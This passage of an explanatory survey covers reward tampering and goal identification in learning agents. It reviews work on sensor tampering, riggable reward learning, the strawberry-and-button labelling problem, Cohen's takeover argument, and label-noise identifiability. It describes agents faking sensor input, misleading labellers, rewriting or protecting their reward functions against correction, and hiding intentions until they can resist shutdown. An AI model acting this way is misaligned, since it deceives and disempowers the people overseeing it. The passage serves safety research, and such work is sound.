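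The constrained agent gains nothing from inverting its sensors, but it might still tamper with them. In the neutral position, for instance, sensors stuck at 0 pass the test because both goals give 0 there. The agent might jam them by accident, or somebody else might do it on purpose. Everitt and Hutter reply that disabling a sensor usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent with no incentive won't make. That seems fair for a soldered-in camera, but less so when the sensor is a tired employee whom the agent can mislead just by writing a confusing report.

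If the pool of candidates includes "utility is whatever the sensors show", evidence cannot eliminate it, because every observed reward fits it, whether forged or genuine. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent that takes this candidate seriously may have a direct reason to tamper, though they think the candidate's prior probability might be small enough to do no harm. They proved their result only for an agent that acts once and left longer sequences of actions for later work.

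Everitt and Hutter thought that a more direct design, an agent that models the distortion and maximises the inner reward, would probably avoid wireheading. The construction removes the need to specify that model, which is hard because someone would have to define for the agent which of its internal states represent a tampered sensor, and those states are not easy to identify in a neural network. Getting two probabilities from the agent and comparing them is much easier.

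### Choosing which parent to ask

The inverted sensors leave the agent's average belief unchanged but reverse what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give separate names to the two problems that can arise here. They consider agents that learn a reward function while acting on it, and so can choose actions for their effect on human feedback.

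A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can change the reward function it will end up with on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on background facts about the environment, so that learning means finding out which environment the agent is in. For a history h of actions and observations and possible environments μ, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

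P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over μ.

The history provides evidence about the environment, and the environment determines the reward function R. The agent's actions can't affect R in any other way.

In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as her goal. Banking is easier, so she gets a reward of 10 if she ends up with the banker's reward function and 1 if she ends up with the doctor's. If she knows that her parents agree but not which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either parent tells her which one it is. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", the process is riggable, because she can choose her goal by choosing which parent to ask.

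Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Whichever parent she asks, she has an even chance of each goal, so the process is unriggable, but it is still influenceable. If her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", asking her mother makes banking the right goal and asking her father makes medicine right, so no fact about the world determines the right goal before she asks.

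Rigging can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by the standard of every goal it might have. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever goal is right, the child in the riggable case still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get after asking her father. Yet asking her father is better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of certain sacrifice. Under any riggable process, the best policy will make one after some reshuffling of which reward functions the process assigns to which answers.

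They also trained agents on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. Every turn carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that asks nobody stays evenly divided between the goals. The experimenters count the mother's answer as correct and compare the standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, which pursues the goal it would have learned by walking straight to the mother.

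| What the agent believes | Standard agent's best plan | What it expects | What it really gets | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" (riggable) | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" (riggable) | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely (unriggable but influenceable) | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
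| Parents agree, answer unknown (uninfluenceable) | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent walks to its mother and back to hear an answer it already knows. In the second row, the agent also knows what both parents would say, but it avoids asking because only a spoken answer counts as evidence. Until someone speaks, it can keep giving the easy goal half the weight. Neither agent has tampered with a sensor, and both behave this way because of how their designers defined the evidence.

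Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one over a larger set of possible environments. The two processes have the same average reward function after every history, so the best behaviour is the same for both.

An agent with an unriggable learning process can still tamper with its goals. In another of the paper's examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white and wants white to win or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides. Each goal keeps a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. The equivalent uninfluenceable process would recommend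 the same swap, because the construction can use strange mixtures of rewards as reward functions. For the child with independent parents, it assigns the world where both say "banker" one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Proving that a process is unriggable therefore rules out certain sacrifices, but the agent may still change its goals so that it wants to lose.

Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual can make any process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that person *would* have written had nobody switched the agent on, a forged note gives it no information about that reward.

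An agent can still have reason to tamper when its goal is uninfluenceable. If its fixed goal is to make the teacher smile as often as possible, nothing it does can change that goal, but it has a strong reason to drug the teacher. Armstrong and colleagues also note that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a "parent" and as "asking".

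### Drawing the incentive

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe these designs and several others in one notation, the *causal influence diagram*. This is a causal graph in which squares mark the agent's decisions, diamonds mark what it maximises and circles mark everything else. Solid arrows show causes, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

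An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would raise its reward. In the diagram, this requires a chain of solid and dotted arrows from a decision, through that thing, to a reward. Without such a chain, the agent has no such incentive. With one, it may still have none, because the actual effect could be zero. If every chain from a quantity to the reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only possible incentive to influence that quantity is to make it more informative. *MONA* (2025) applies the same kind of test to an agent that optimises one step at a time, and proves that it has no incentive to control later states and rewards.

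Everitt and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to tamper than guard the reward, because they expect a capable enough agent to get around most locks and encryption. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how a reward-seeking agent that still has this incentive might hide its intentions until it can take over, because it would need to keep people from ending its tampering or switching it off. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams cover incentives but not side effects, and an agent with no chain of arrows to its sensor might still break the sensor by accident. Their analysis also assumes that training produces an agent with the objective the designers chose.

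Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. *Reward function tampering* changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. *Input tampering* leaves the program alone but gives it false information. For example, a self-driving car tampers with the input if it finds a bug in its GPS receiver and stops driving because the bug makes it seem to have arrived.

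### Keeping the input honest

In one example of input tampering, an agent is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area, and its reward depends on what its camera shows. Certain squares let it tape small pictures of diamonds to the lens. A standard agent covers its view with these pictures and then stands in the goal area.

One possible remedy is to make the reward depend on the entire history of actions and observations. The reward program can then check whether the agent visited the picture squares and withhold the reward if it did. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But their proof uses a function that rewards only following that policy, and a designer who already had the policy could simply install it.

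The other remedy, Hibbard's, makes the reward depend on what the agent believes about the world. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward program must interpret those beliefs correctly, a condition his examples didn't bring out. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one state and records this as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward program would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may resist improvements to its own model. Everitt and colleagues can remove that incentive by having the agent plan as if it would keep using its present model. The program must still interpret the beliefs accurately, or the agent may learn to record beliefs that the program misreads.

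The incentive to tamper also depends on whether the agent and the reward program share a camera. If they do, the agent has the same reason to keep the picture clear as Hibbard's agent had with its switch. Separate cameras remove that reason, so giving the reward program its own camera might make tampering more attractive.

### Keeping the reward function honest

In the grid for reward function tampering, the reward program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. Visiting the user's square corrects this, and two other squares let the agent flip the sign of each reward itself. A standard agent makes both signs positive and collects both rocks and diamonds.

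Under *current reward function optimisation*, the agent scores imagined futures with the reward function it has now, as the agent in *Embedded Agency* runs its plans through the present box. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an earlier result that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent judges futures this way. "Harmless" needs qualifying, because an agent that foresees how a changed reward function would alter its later actions will protect the present one, as Yudkowsky's AI protected its goal G3. On the grid, such an agent therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks.

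Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the agent plan as though its present reward function would govern all its later actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the user out. On the grid, it accepts the correction and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. But it also won't protect a good reward function from a bad edit. The result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

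A counterfactual agent instead pursues the reward function it would have had if it had followed a safe, fixed policy. If that policy is to visit the user, and the agent knows the visit would have led to a reward for diamonds, it gathers diamonds. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, including one prompted by something the agent has just done.

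*Direct learning* comes closest to the value learner that Grace described. The agent maximises the intended reward, which is a latent variable, and treats the user's data only as evidence about it. Under assumptions like those above, its only possible incentive to influence the data is to make them more informative. This is an improvement over an agent with an incentive to make the data favourable, but Everitt and colleagues mention that a direct learning agent might still forcefully interrogate the user.

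*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports a blunter objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to a prominent design of this kind, which is that nobody knows how to build it, and anyone who could build it wouldn't know how to build it correctly. Everitt and colleagues identify a specific difficulty in choosing the *likelihood function*. A direct learner needs this function to give the probability of each piece of user data for each possible intended reward. Designers often derive it by assuming that users pursue what they want more or less rationally, but data that the agent has corrupted may not fit that assumption. With the wrong likelihood function, the agent may dismiss an honest correction as noise. Within the model, the agent can't learn the right function from data because the intended reward never appears in the data, so the designer has to specify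 the function.

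## Can labelled data tell a learner that the label is not the goal?

A direct learner needs someone to specify how the intended reward produces the user's data. Yudkowsky argues that a learner can't instead work out the target from labelled examples, even if it sees many of them, because the immediate causes of a label predict it better than the target does. He argues that this failure becomes clearer as the learner gets smarter.

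### A strawberry, a button and a banana peel

His example comes from *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. People want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person (the placer) puts various objects on the pedestal. Another (the labeller) watches and presses a button to mark a positive example whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there.

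After training, the AI has to come up with its own objects. It might buy a strawberry, make a plastic one that fools the labeller, or build a robot that presses the button itself. The button gets pressed in all three cases. Hiring someone to watch for fakes and press an override button doesn't help much, because the AI can fool or bypass that person too.

The label comes at the end of a chain of seven links: a farm grows a strawberry, the strawberry exists, the placer carries it to the pedestal, it sits there, the labeller sees it, she classifies it, and she presses the button. The designers want the AI to learn about the strawberry on the pedestal, but they can indicate it only through the labeller's judgement and her button press.

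Suppose the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. That label comes from the slip, not from anything about strawberries or farms or from the labeller's opinion of scarves. To predict labels as accurately as possible, a learner has to take into account that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor.

Yudkowsky claims that, in general, a concept further down the chain includes whatever matters from further up. If strawberry-shaped things make the labeller press the button, then "things that get the button pressed" covers strawberry-shaped things. It also covers slips, which "strawberry" can't. This claim is a theorem of information theory, called the *data processing inequality*, when each link affects the label only through the next one. A later link then always carries at least as much information about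 the label as an earlier one.

He thinks experiments lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the AI is unsure whether the label marks strawberries or button presses, and tests this by pressing the button when no strawberry is present. It gets a positive label, which seems to show that the label marked button presses all along.

The problem might also appear only after developers have tested the AI for a long time and seen nothing wrong. An AI that understands fruit but not people can't represent the labeller's psychology, so "strawberry" may be the concept it has that best fits the labels. Once it understands people, a concept that includes the labeller's psychology will fit the old labels better.

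### What a thousand labels can settle

To measure how much better the button concept predicts, suppose the learner has 1,000 labels, 10 of which are slips, and scores each model by its *log loss*. This is the sum of −ln(p) over all the labels, where p is the probability the model gave to the label that occurred, so a perfect model scores 0.

The obvious strawberry model treats the mistakes as random noise. It expects the label to match the object 99% of the time, so its loss is

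−(990 × ln 0.99 + 10 × ln 0.01) = 9.95 + 46.05 ≈ 56 nats, or about 81 bits.

Suppose the learner can also see the control room floor, and that a peel was there before each slip and at no other time. The model "whatever presses the button" then predicts every label with zero loss. A gap of 56 nats (units of natural logarithm) between the two models' losses makes the observed labels about 2 × 10²⁴ times as probable under the button model as under the strawberry model. A learner would need prior odds greater than that ratio to still favour the strawberry model.

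But the noise model is easy to improve on. In a better strawberry model, the target is a strawberry on the pedestal, and the labeller presses the button when she sees one or when she slips on a peel. This model also predicts every label. The two models still fit the labels equally well if peels cause slips only some of the time. Suppose there were 20 peels and the labeller slipped on 10 of them. The best either model can do is to give each of those 20 labels a probability of one half, for a total log loss of 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats.

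| Model | What counts as the goal | Loss if every peel causes a slip | Loss if half of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry plus 1% random noise | Strawberries | 56.0 nats | 56.0 nats |
| Strawberry plus an explicit model of slips | Strawberries | 0 | 13.9 nats |
| Whatever presses the button | Presses | 0 | 13.9 nats |

The last two models contain the same people, objects and peels, with the same probabilities, and differ only in which variable they mark as the goal. By Bayes' rule,

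The labels are equally probable whether the goal is the strawberry or the press, so seeing them doesn't change the odds between the two: P(strawberry is the goal | labels) / P(press is the goal | labels) = P(strawberry is the goal) / P(press is the goal) × 1.

The 1 at the end is the ratio of how well the two models predict the labels. It stays at 1 no matter how many labels the learner gets, so the labels don't change its preference between the two goals.

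The experiment doesn't distinguish the two models either. If the AI presses the button itself, both models predict a positive label, since both include the fact that pressing the button produces one. A plastic strawberry gives the same result, as long as the strawberry model includes the fact that fakes can fool the labeller. The test favours the button model only if a positive label means a positive instance of the goal, an ambiguity that divided Grace's commenters in 2015.

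Some learners have that meaning built in. If a learner's goal is by definition whichever concept best separates the positive labels from the negative ones, Yudkowsky is right about it, and 81 bits measures how strongly the slips push it towards the button. A learner that represents the target and the label separately can attribute the slips to the labelling instead. So accuracy can show how the labels arise, but the learner's prior or architecture has to determine which variable to value.

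A general preference for simple explanations may not be enough to identify the goal. Both models need the same description of slips, so its length favours neither. If the learner already has all seven links in its model, picking one as the goal takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, whichever one it is. But the learner might have no variable that corresponds to strawberries. Repeated labels from independent people can help it construct one, but it would still need a reason to value that variable over the button.

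### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a similar conclusion about reward. They find that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

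Michael Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. This assumes away the problem of measuring goodness. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number off the image, and the agent receives it as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far:

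- the reward equals the number on the box (Cohen calls this the *distal* model);
- the reward equals the number the camera sees (the *proximal* model).

The reward could also track something else, such as the number sent down the wire after the program has read it. To test whether the reward tracks the number on the box or the number the camera sees, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper. Cohen concludes that the agent will then drop the box hypothesis and start working to control what the camera sees.

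Six assumptions lead from this setup to disaster:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that goes through a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds to work out what earns reward.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth. It wouldn't test a one-in-a-billion possibility if it cared only about its next five rewards. It would test two comparably likely hypotheses if the test were cheap and it had a long time to use the answer.
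3. The agent's prior does not hugely favour the box. Cohen expects this to fail for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a story about planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess. But an agent whose work requires it to understand cameras and computers can represent the camera hypothesis at little extra cost.
4. Testing is cheap. This could fail for a *myopic* agent, which cares only about the near future, since the test would use up much of the time it cares about.
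5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward. Cohen thinks designers might make this false by sealing the AI in a room with its operator, letting it act only by displaying text, and having it care only about rewards it gets before the door opens.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win. Here the weaker players are the people who would like to switch it off.

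If all six assumptions hold, Cohen expects the agent to take over the world, because a smaller theft would get it shut down and it always gains something from more security. For example, it would use energy that people wanted for growing food to cut the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million.

An interviewer asked why the designers couldn't hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this signal also has to reach the agent somehow. If the designers press a button to cancel a reward, the camera hypothesis becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is slightly more complicated but fits the evidence as well as before. He thought that enough such moves might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that an agent would never consider it, and he wanted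 people to look into whether that could work.

Cohen also finds the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers a goal from what people do. One hypothesis is that people acted to get good results. Another is that they acted to have humanlike actions recorded on the agent's machine, since everything the agent saw them do reliably had that result. Cohen thinks the agent is a bit more likely here to dismiss the second hypothesis from the start.

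The argument makes a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim, that no observation can refute the camera hypothesis, is correct because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. The stronger claim is that the paper test refutes the box hypothesis. The test does refute "the reward I receive always equals the number on the box", but not "my goal is the number on the box, and I read it through a camera that paper can block", which predicts the test's result perfectly. This second version has the same form as the strawberry model with slips. Cohen et al. therefore show that evidence can't decide between the camera hypothesis and this version of the box hypothesis. Whether the agent ends up favouring the camera hypothesis depends on how it connects reward to its goal.

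A tie is still dangerous, because an agent that takes both hypotheses seriously may want to satisfy both. Suppose honest work brings the number on the box to 0.9. The agent could instead tape a paper with a 1 on it over the camera and do the same work blind, which would bring the number on the box to only 0.85. If p is the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, the taped plan is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.85, which is more than 0.9 whenever p is above one third. If p is between one third and one half, the agent would tape over the camera even though it thinks the box is more likely to be its goal.

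### Does reward tell the agent what to want?

Cohen's agent treats reward as information about a goal that it is trying to discover. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward does not usually play this role in training. His example is a person who trains an AI to put trash in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the AI's habits of recognising and grabbing trash. Later the AI learns that the button causes these changes, so it can predict that pressing the button itself would make it press the button more in future. Turner sees no reason why it would want that. If it has come to care about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, because it would put away less trash if it came to care about the button instead.

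Turner disputes the common reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward and so should produce agents that want reward. He says that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who mainly want it. He also points out that selection can't separate things that always go together. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for agents that want reward, to reach the goal, or to reach red things.

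That is the tie from the strawberry example, which Turner and Cohen use for opposite purposes. Cohen stresses that the data never rule out the label as the goal, while Turner stresses that they never single it out. The tie in Turner's example holds only while reward and goal match perfectly. Once the labeller starts slipping on peels, an agent that pursues presses can earn more reward than one that pursues strawberries, and training will favour it if it ever happens to discover the trick. Turner accepts a version of this, agreeing that an AI that hits the button by chance early in training will become more likely to hit it again. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

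Cohen's answer in Hear This Idea goes back to the video games. An agent that meets a new game has to find out what counts as success, and it can do so only by treating some observation, such as the score, as information about its goal. Any such observation arrives through a physical channel that the agent can interfere with. He also thinks evolution is a poor comparison. Evolution works slowly and acts only on lives that people have actually lived, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could generate such cases and correct the agent's behaviour before they occur.

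Turner and Cohen disagree more about what an agent does with its knowledge than about what it can work out. Turner's trash collector can form the hypothesis that the button causes reward, so Turner needn't deny that the agent is as good at forming hypotheses as a person. He rejects the premise, which comes before Cohen's list of assumptions, that the agent looks to reward to find out what it should want. Cohen would describe the same trash collector as having an enormous prior in favour of the distal model, so that his assumption about priors fails. He makes a similar point about chess. He would say that a program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win, and he thinks both descriptions mean the same thing.

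The video game example partly supports Cohen, because it shows that a capable agent must sometimes take guidance from a score. But it doesn't show that the agent will value the score outside the game. A person can want to win at pinball without wanting to rewire the machine. Cohen's argument also assumes that the AI keeps receiving reward after training. An AI that doesn't has no reward signal to seize, although Cohen expects it to be less useful for tasks that require learning on the job.

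In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly from reward without building an explicit model of the world. This limit is less clear-cut than it seems, because a network trained that way on many different games may learn to model and plan internally. Steven Byrnes's view in *Reward button alignment* (2025), that a brainlike AI will want button presses once it has experienced a few, lies between Turner's and Cohen's. It conflicts with Turner's expectation that reward will be at most a secondary motive. But it also implies that the AI must experience button presses before it wants them, whereas for Cohen's agent the right hypothesis about the button might be enough. Experiments are needed to settle whether today's language models pursue the task or the grader.

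### Asking, and staying close to precedent

If the AI can't learn the difference by testing real objects, it could ask the labeller. Arbital suggests that the AI describe the competing concepts in words, or an imaginary case in detail from several angles. The labeller presses the button when she sees a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, but if the AI tells her about an object that looks exactly like a strawberry and came out of a mould, she says that isn't what she meant.

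Asking the labeller can therefore distinguish "strawberry" from "looks like a strawberry to the labeller", which the button could not. But her answer is also a label. "Whatever gets the labeller to answer yes" will predict her answers at least as well as "what the labeller means", and an AI with that goal would word its descriptions to get a yes. Asking helps a learner that already treats her answers as evidence about something else, but it doesn't teach a learner to treat them that way.

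With *conservatism*, the AI doesn't have to choose a concept. It tries to reach its goal through events as similar as possible to the ones that earned positive labels. If the placer always bought strawberries at one supermarket, the AI buys the same brand there. It avoids plastic fruit and robots with little legs because they have no precedent. But it also avoids good new methods, which are often the reason for building it. And it needs a sensible measure of similarity, because a scarf on the pedestal with a banana peel on the control room floor is also a precedent.

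Cohen discusses a related method called *quantilization*, in which an AI imitates a person, but only the best fraction of what that person might do. If the imitation were exact, the AI would never do something that no human would do. But real imitations are uncertain, and an AI might give a strange plan a one-in-a-million chance only because it can't rule the plan out. If the designers ask for the best trillionth of behaviour, the AI can choose that plan as readily as anything the person would really do, so it behaves like an ordinary optimiser again.

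### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that avoids new and drastic actions without anyone listing them. The agent keeps many models of the world and ranks them by probability. It takes models from the top of the ranking until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, and then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

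π = argmax over π of [min over models ν in the top set of V(π, ν)],

where V(π, ν) is the reward that policy π would earn if model ν were true. A higher β brings in more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

In the example with the taped camera, suppose the agent assigns 60% probability to the camera hypothesis and 40% to the box hypothesis. If β is 0.5, it considers only the camera hypothesis and covers the lens. If β is 0.95, it considers both. Covering the lens then has a worst case of 0.85 and honest work 0.9, so the agent works honestly. It still doesn't know which hypothesis is right, and its pessimism also discourages it from experimenting to find out.

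An agent this cautious might never do anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, who could be a human. At each step the agent estimates how well the mentor would do, and if that beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that for any event in a chosen class, designers can set β high enough that the agent will very probably never be the first to cause it, without anyone having to describe the event in advance. The agent breaks the rational planning assumption in Cohen's later argument, since it doesn't weigh its uncertainty in the usual way.

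The proofs assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers, and in the general case nobody can compute the agent's beliefs in a reasonable time. The guarantee also covers only events that have never happened before, so if the mentor once covers the camera, even by accident, the theorem no longer protects against the agent doing so. In the interview, Cohen pointed to RAMBO, a practical design by Marc Rigter and colleagues in which one neural network learns a policy with high reward while another learns a model of the world that makes the reward low but still fits past data. They tested it on *offline* learning, where the agent works from a fixed set of records. Cohen thought it plausible that a scaled-up version could be both safe and superhuman.

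### Keeping the concept simple

Arbital's remaining proposal is to limit how complicated the strawberry concept may become. Once the AI has learned the concept well enough, the designers could freeze the concept's complexity. They could also have the algorithm keep everything it infers about the labeller in a separate part of its model, or watch for when facts about her start to enter the strawberry concept.

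Yudkowsky worries that an AI that is not allowed to refer to the labeller will end up doing so indirectly. It might settle on a property of the object so complicated that it amounts to a model of how she would react to the object, in which case a plastic strawberry that fools her would count as a strawberry. The AI would have an incentive to do this because such a property predicts the labels better.

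The thousand labels suggest that this incentive is strong when the strawberry concept has to explain every label by itself. The learner can then gain up to 81 bits by building the labeller's mistakes into the concept, and a limit on complexity has to outweigh that whole gain. If the learner also has an explicit model of slips, that model already provides the 81 bits, and complicating the strawberry concept gains nothing. The limit is therefore much more likely to hold in a learner that represents the labeller separately, and such a learner needs it less. The same is true for deceptive fakes, but only if the model of the labeller includes the ways they fool her.

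Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposes a small version of the problem, in which researchers would try to build an algorithm that has a causal model of its surroundings, can learn concepts about any part of that model and can adopt one as its goal. The algorithm must be able to fake its own sensory input but pursue the real object anyway. The strawberry article adds a labeller who makes regular mistakes and a button that the AI can reach. It also suggests introducing some ways of manipulating the labeller only after training, since an algorithm might pass every earlier test simply because it hadn't discovered that she could be fooled.

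## What extra information lets a learner recover a hidden target from its labels?

One person's button presses are equally consistent with the learner's goal being the strawberry or the press, and more presses from the same person won't show which is right. But learners can often get other information. Several people can label the same object, someone outside a situation can give feedback about it, and designers can change how the labels arise. Each of these can make some hidden quantity identifiable, but showing that the quantity is the target takes further assumptions.

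### Three people who make different mistakes

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied a medical version of this problem. They wanted to estimate how often each person who fills in a patient record makes an error when nobody knows the patient's true answer. Their method guesses the true answers, uses the guess to estimate each person's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This can work because patterns of agreement and disagreement between people are evidence of how accurate each person is.

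Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a short derivation for three labellers. Let T be 1 if the object is a strawberry and −1 if it isn't, and code each person's label L the same way. Assume that both values are equally common, for the target and for each person's labels. A labeller's accuracy a is the average of L × T, which equals the share of labels that are right minus the share that are wrong. Someone who is always right has an accuracy of 1, and someone who flips a coin has 0. If two people's errors are independent given the target, then

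a₁ × a₂ = E[L₁T] × E[L₂T] = E[L₁L₂T²] = E[L₁L₂],

because T² is always 1. With balanced values, E[L₁L₂] is the correlation between the two people's labels, which the learner can calculate without ever seeing T.

Two labellers give one equation with two unknowns. A correlation of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, or of 0.96 and 0.5. A third labeller adds one unknown and two equations. If the correlations are 0.48 for the first and second labellers, 0.40 for the first and third, and 0.30 for the second and third, then

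a₁² = (a₁a₂ × a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃) = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64,

so a₁ = √0.64 = 0.8. The other two accuracies are 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. The three people are therefore right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time.

The learner can now weigh the three labellers' votes. If all three call an object a strawberry, the odds that it is one are 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 to 1. If only the best labeller says yes, the odds are 9 to 12, a probability of 43%, so the two weaker labellers narrowly outvote her.

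Accuracies of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5 would produce the same three correlations, but would mean that everybody is usually wrong about which objects are strawberries. The learner can't rule this out from the labels, so it has to assume that people are right more often than not.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cover targets with more than two values and labellers with lopsided errors. They build on a theorem by J. Kruskal. If the target has r possible values, one can write a table for each labeller with a row for each value, giving the probability of each label. The table's *Kruskal rank* I is the largest number such that any I of its rows are linearly independent. When three labellers make independent errors given the target, their joint labels fix all the error rates, up to a renaming of the target's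 values, if

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

For a yes-or-no target, the right side is 6. Each labeller contributes 2 as long as their labels carry any information about the target, so three labellers are enough, and two are not. Targets with more values need more labellers. If the labels are yes or no, five labellers are enough for a target with three or four values, except for a vanishingly small set of error rates. Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. With four yes-or-no labellers and three target values, there are 14 unknowns and 15 equations, one for each independent frequency, yet infinitely many settings of the unknowns fit the same data.

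The theorem also assumes that the number of values is known. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that, in practice, the three people also have to label enough of the same items.

### A fake that fools everyone

These results depend on the labellers making independent errors, but a good plastic strawberry will fool all three people. Let Z stand for "looks like a strawberry", and suppose the labels depend on the object only through Z. If the three people judge Z with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, their labels again have correlations of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The learner calculates 0.8 for the first labeller as before, but this now measures how well she recognises things that *look* like strawberries.

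If looks (Z) match reality (T) 95% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, Z and T have a correlation of 0.9. The first labeller's correlation with T is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so she is right about real strawberries 86% of the time, not 90%. The learner cannot detect the difference, and a thousand more labellers would only make it more certain about Z.

Errors that only some labellers share can instead make the learner rank labellers in the wrong order. Suppose the second and third labellers trained together, which raises their correlation from 0.30 to 0.45. The formula now gives the first labeller √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.45) ≈ 0.65 and the second about 0.73, which reverses their true order. With a fourth labeller, the learner could detect the problem. If all errors are independent, the correlation of labellers 2 and 3 times that of 1 and 4 must equal the correlation of 1 and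 2 times that of 3 and 4. The shared training breaks this equality, but a fake that fools everyone does not, so this test would miss it.

Shared errors are common among language models, which developers now often use as judges of other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine such judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

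9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 in a different set, which made ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies, so choosing better judges may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that these correlations lead a judge to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

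Labellers that work in different ways are probably a better choice. Fu and colleagues, for example, describe finding television interviews with a particular politician by combining a program that recognises his face with one that searches the captions for his name. A bad camera angle makes the first program fail but doesn't affect the second. In the strawberry example, a chemical test would add more than another person looking at it.

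### Which hidden variable is the right one?

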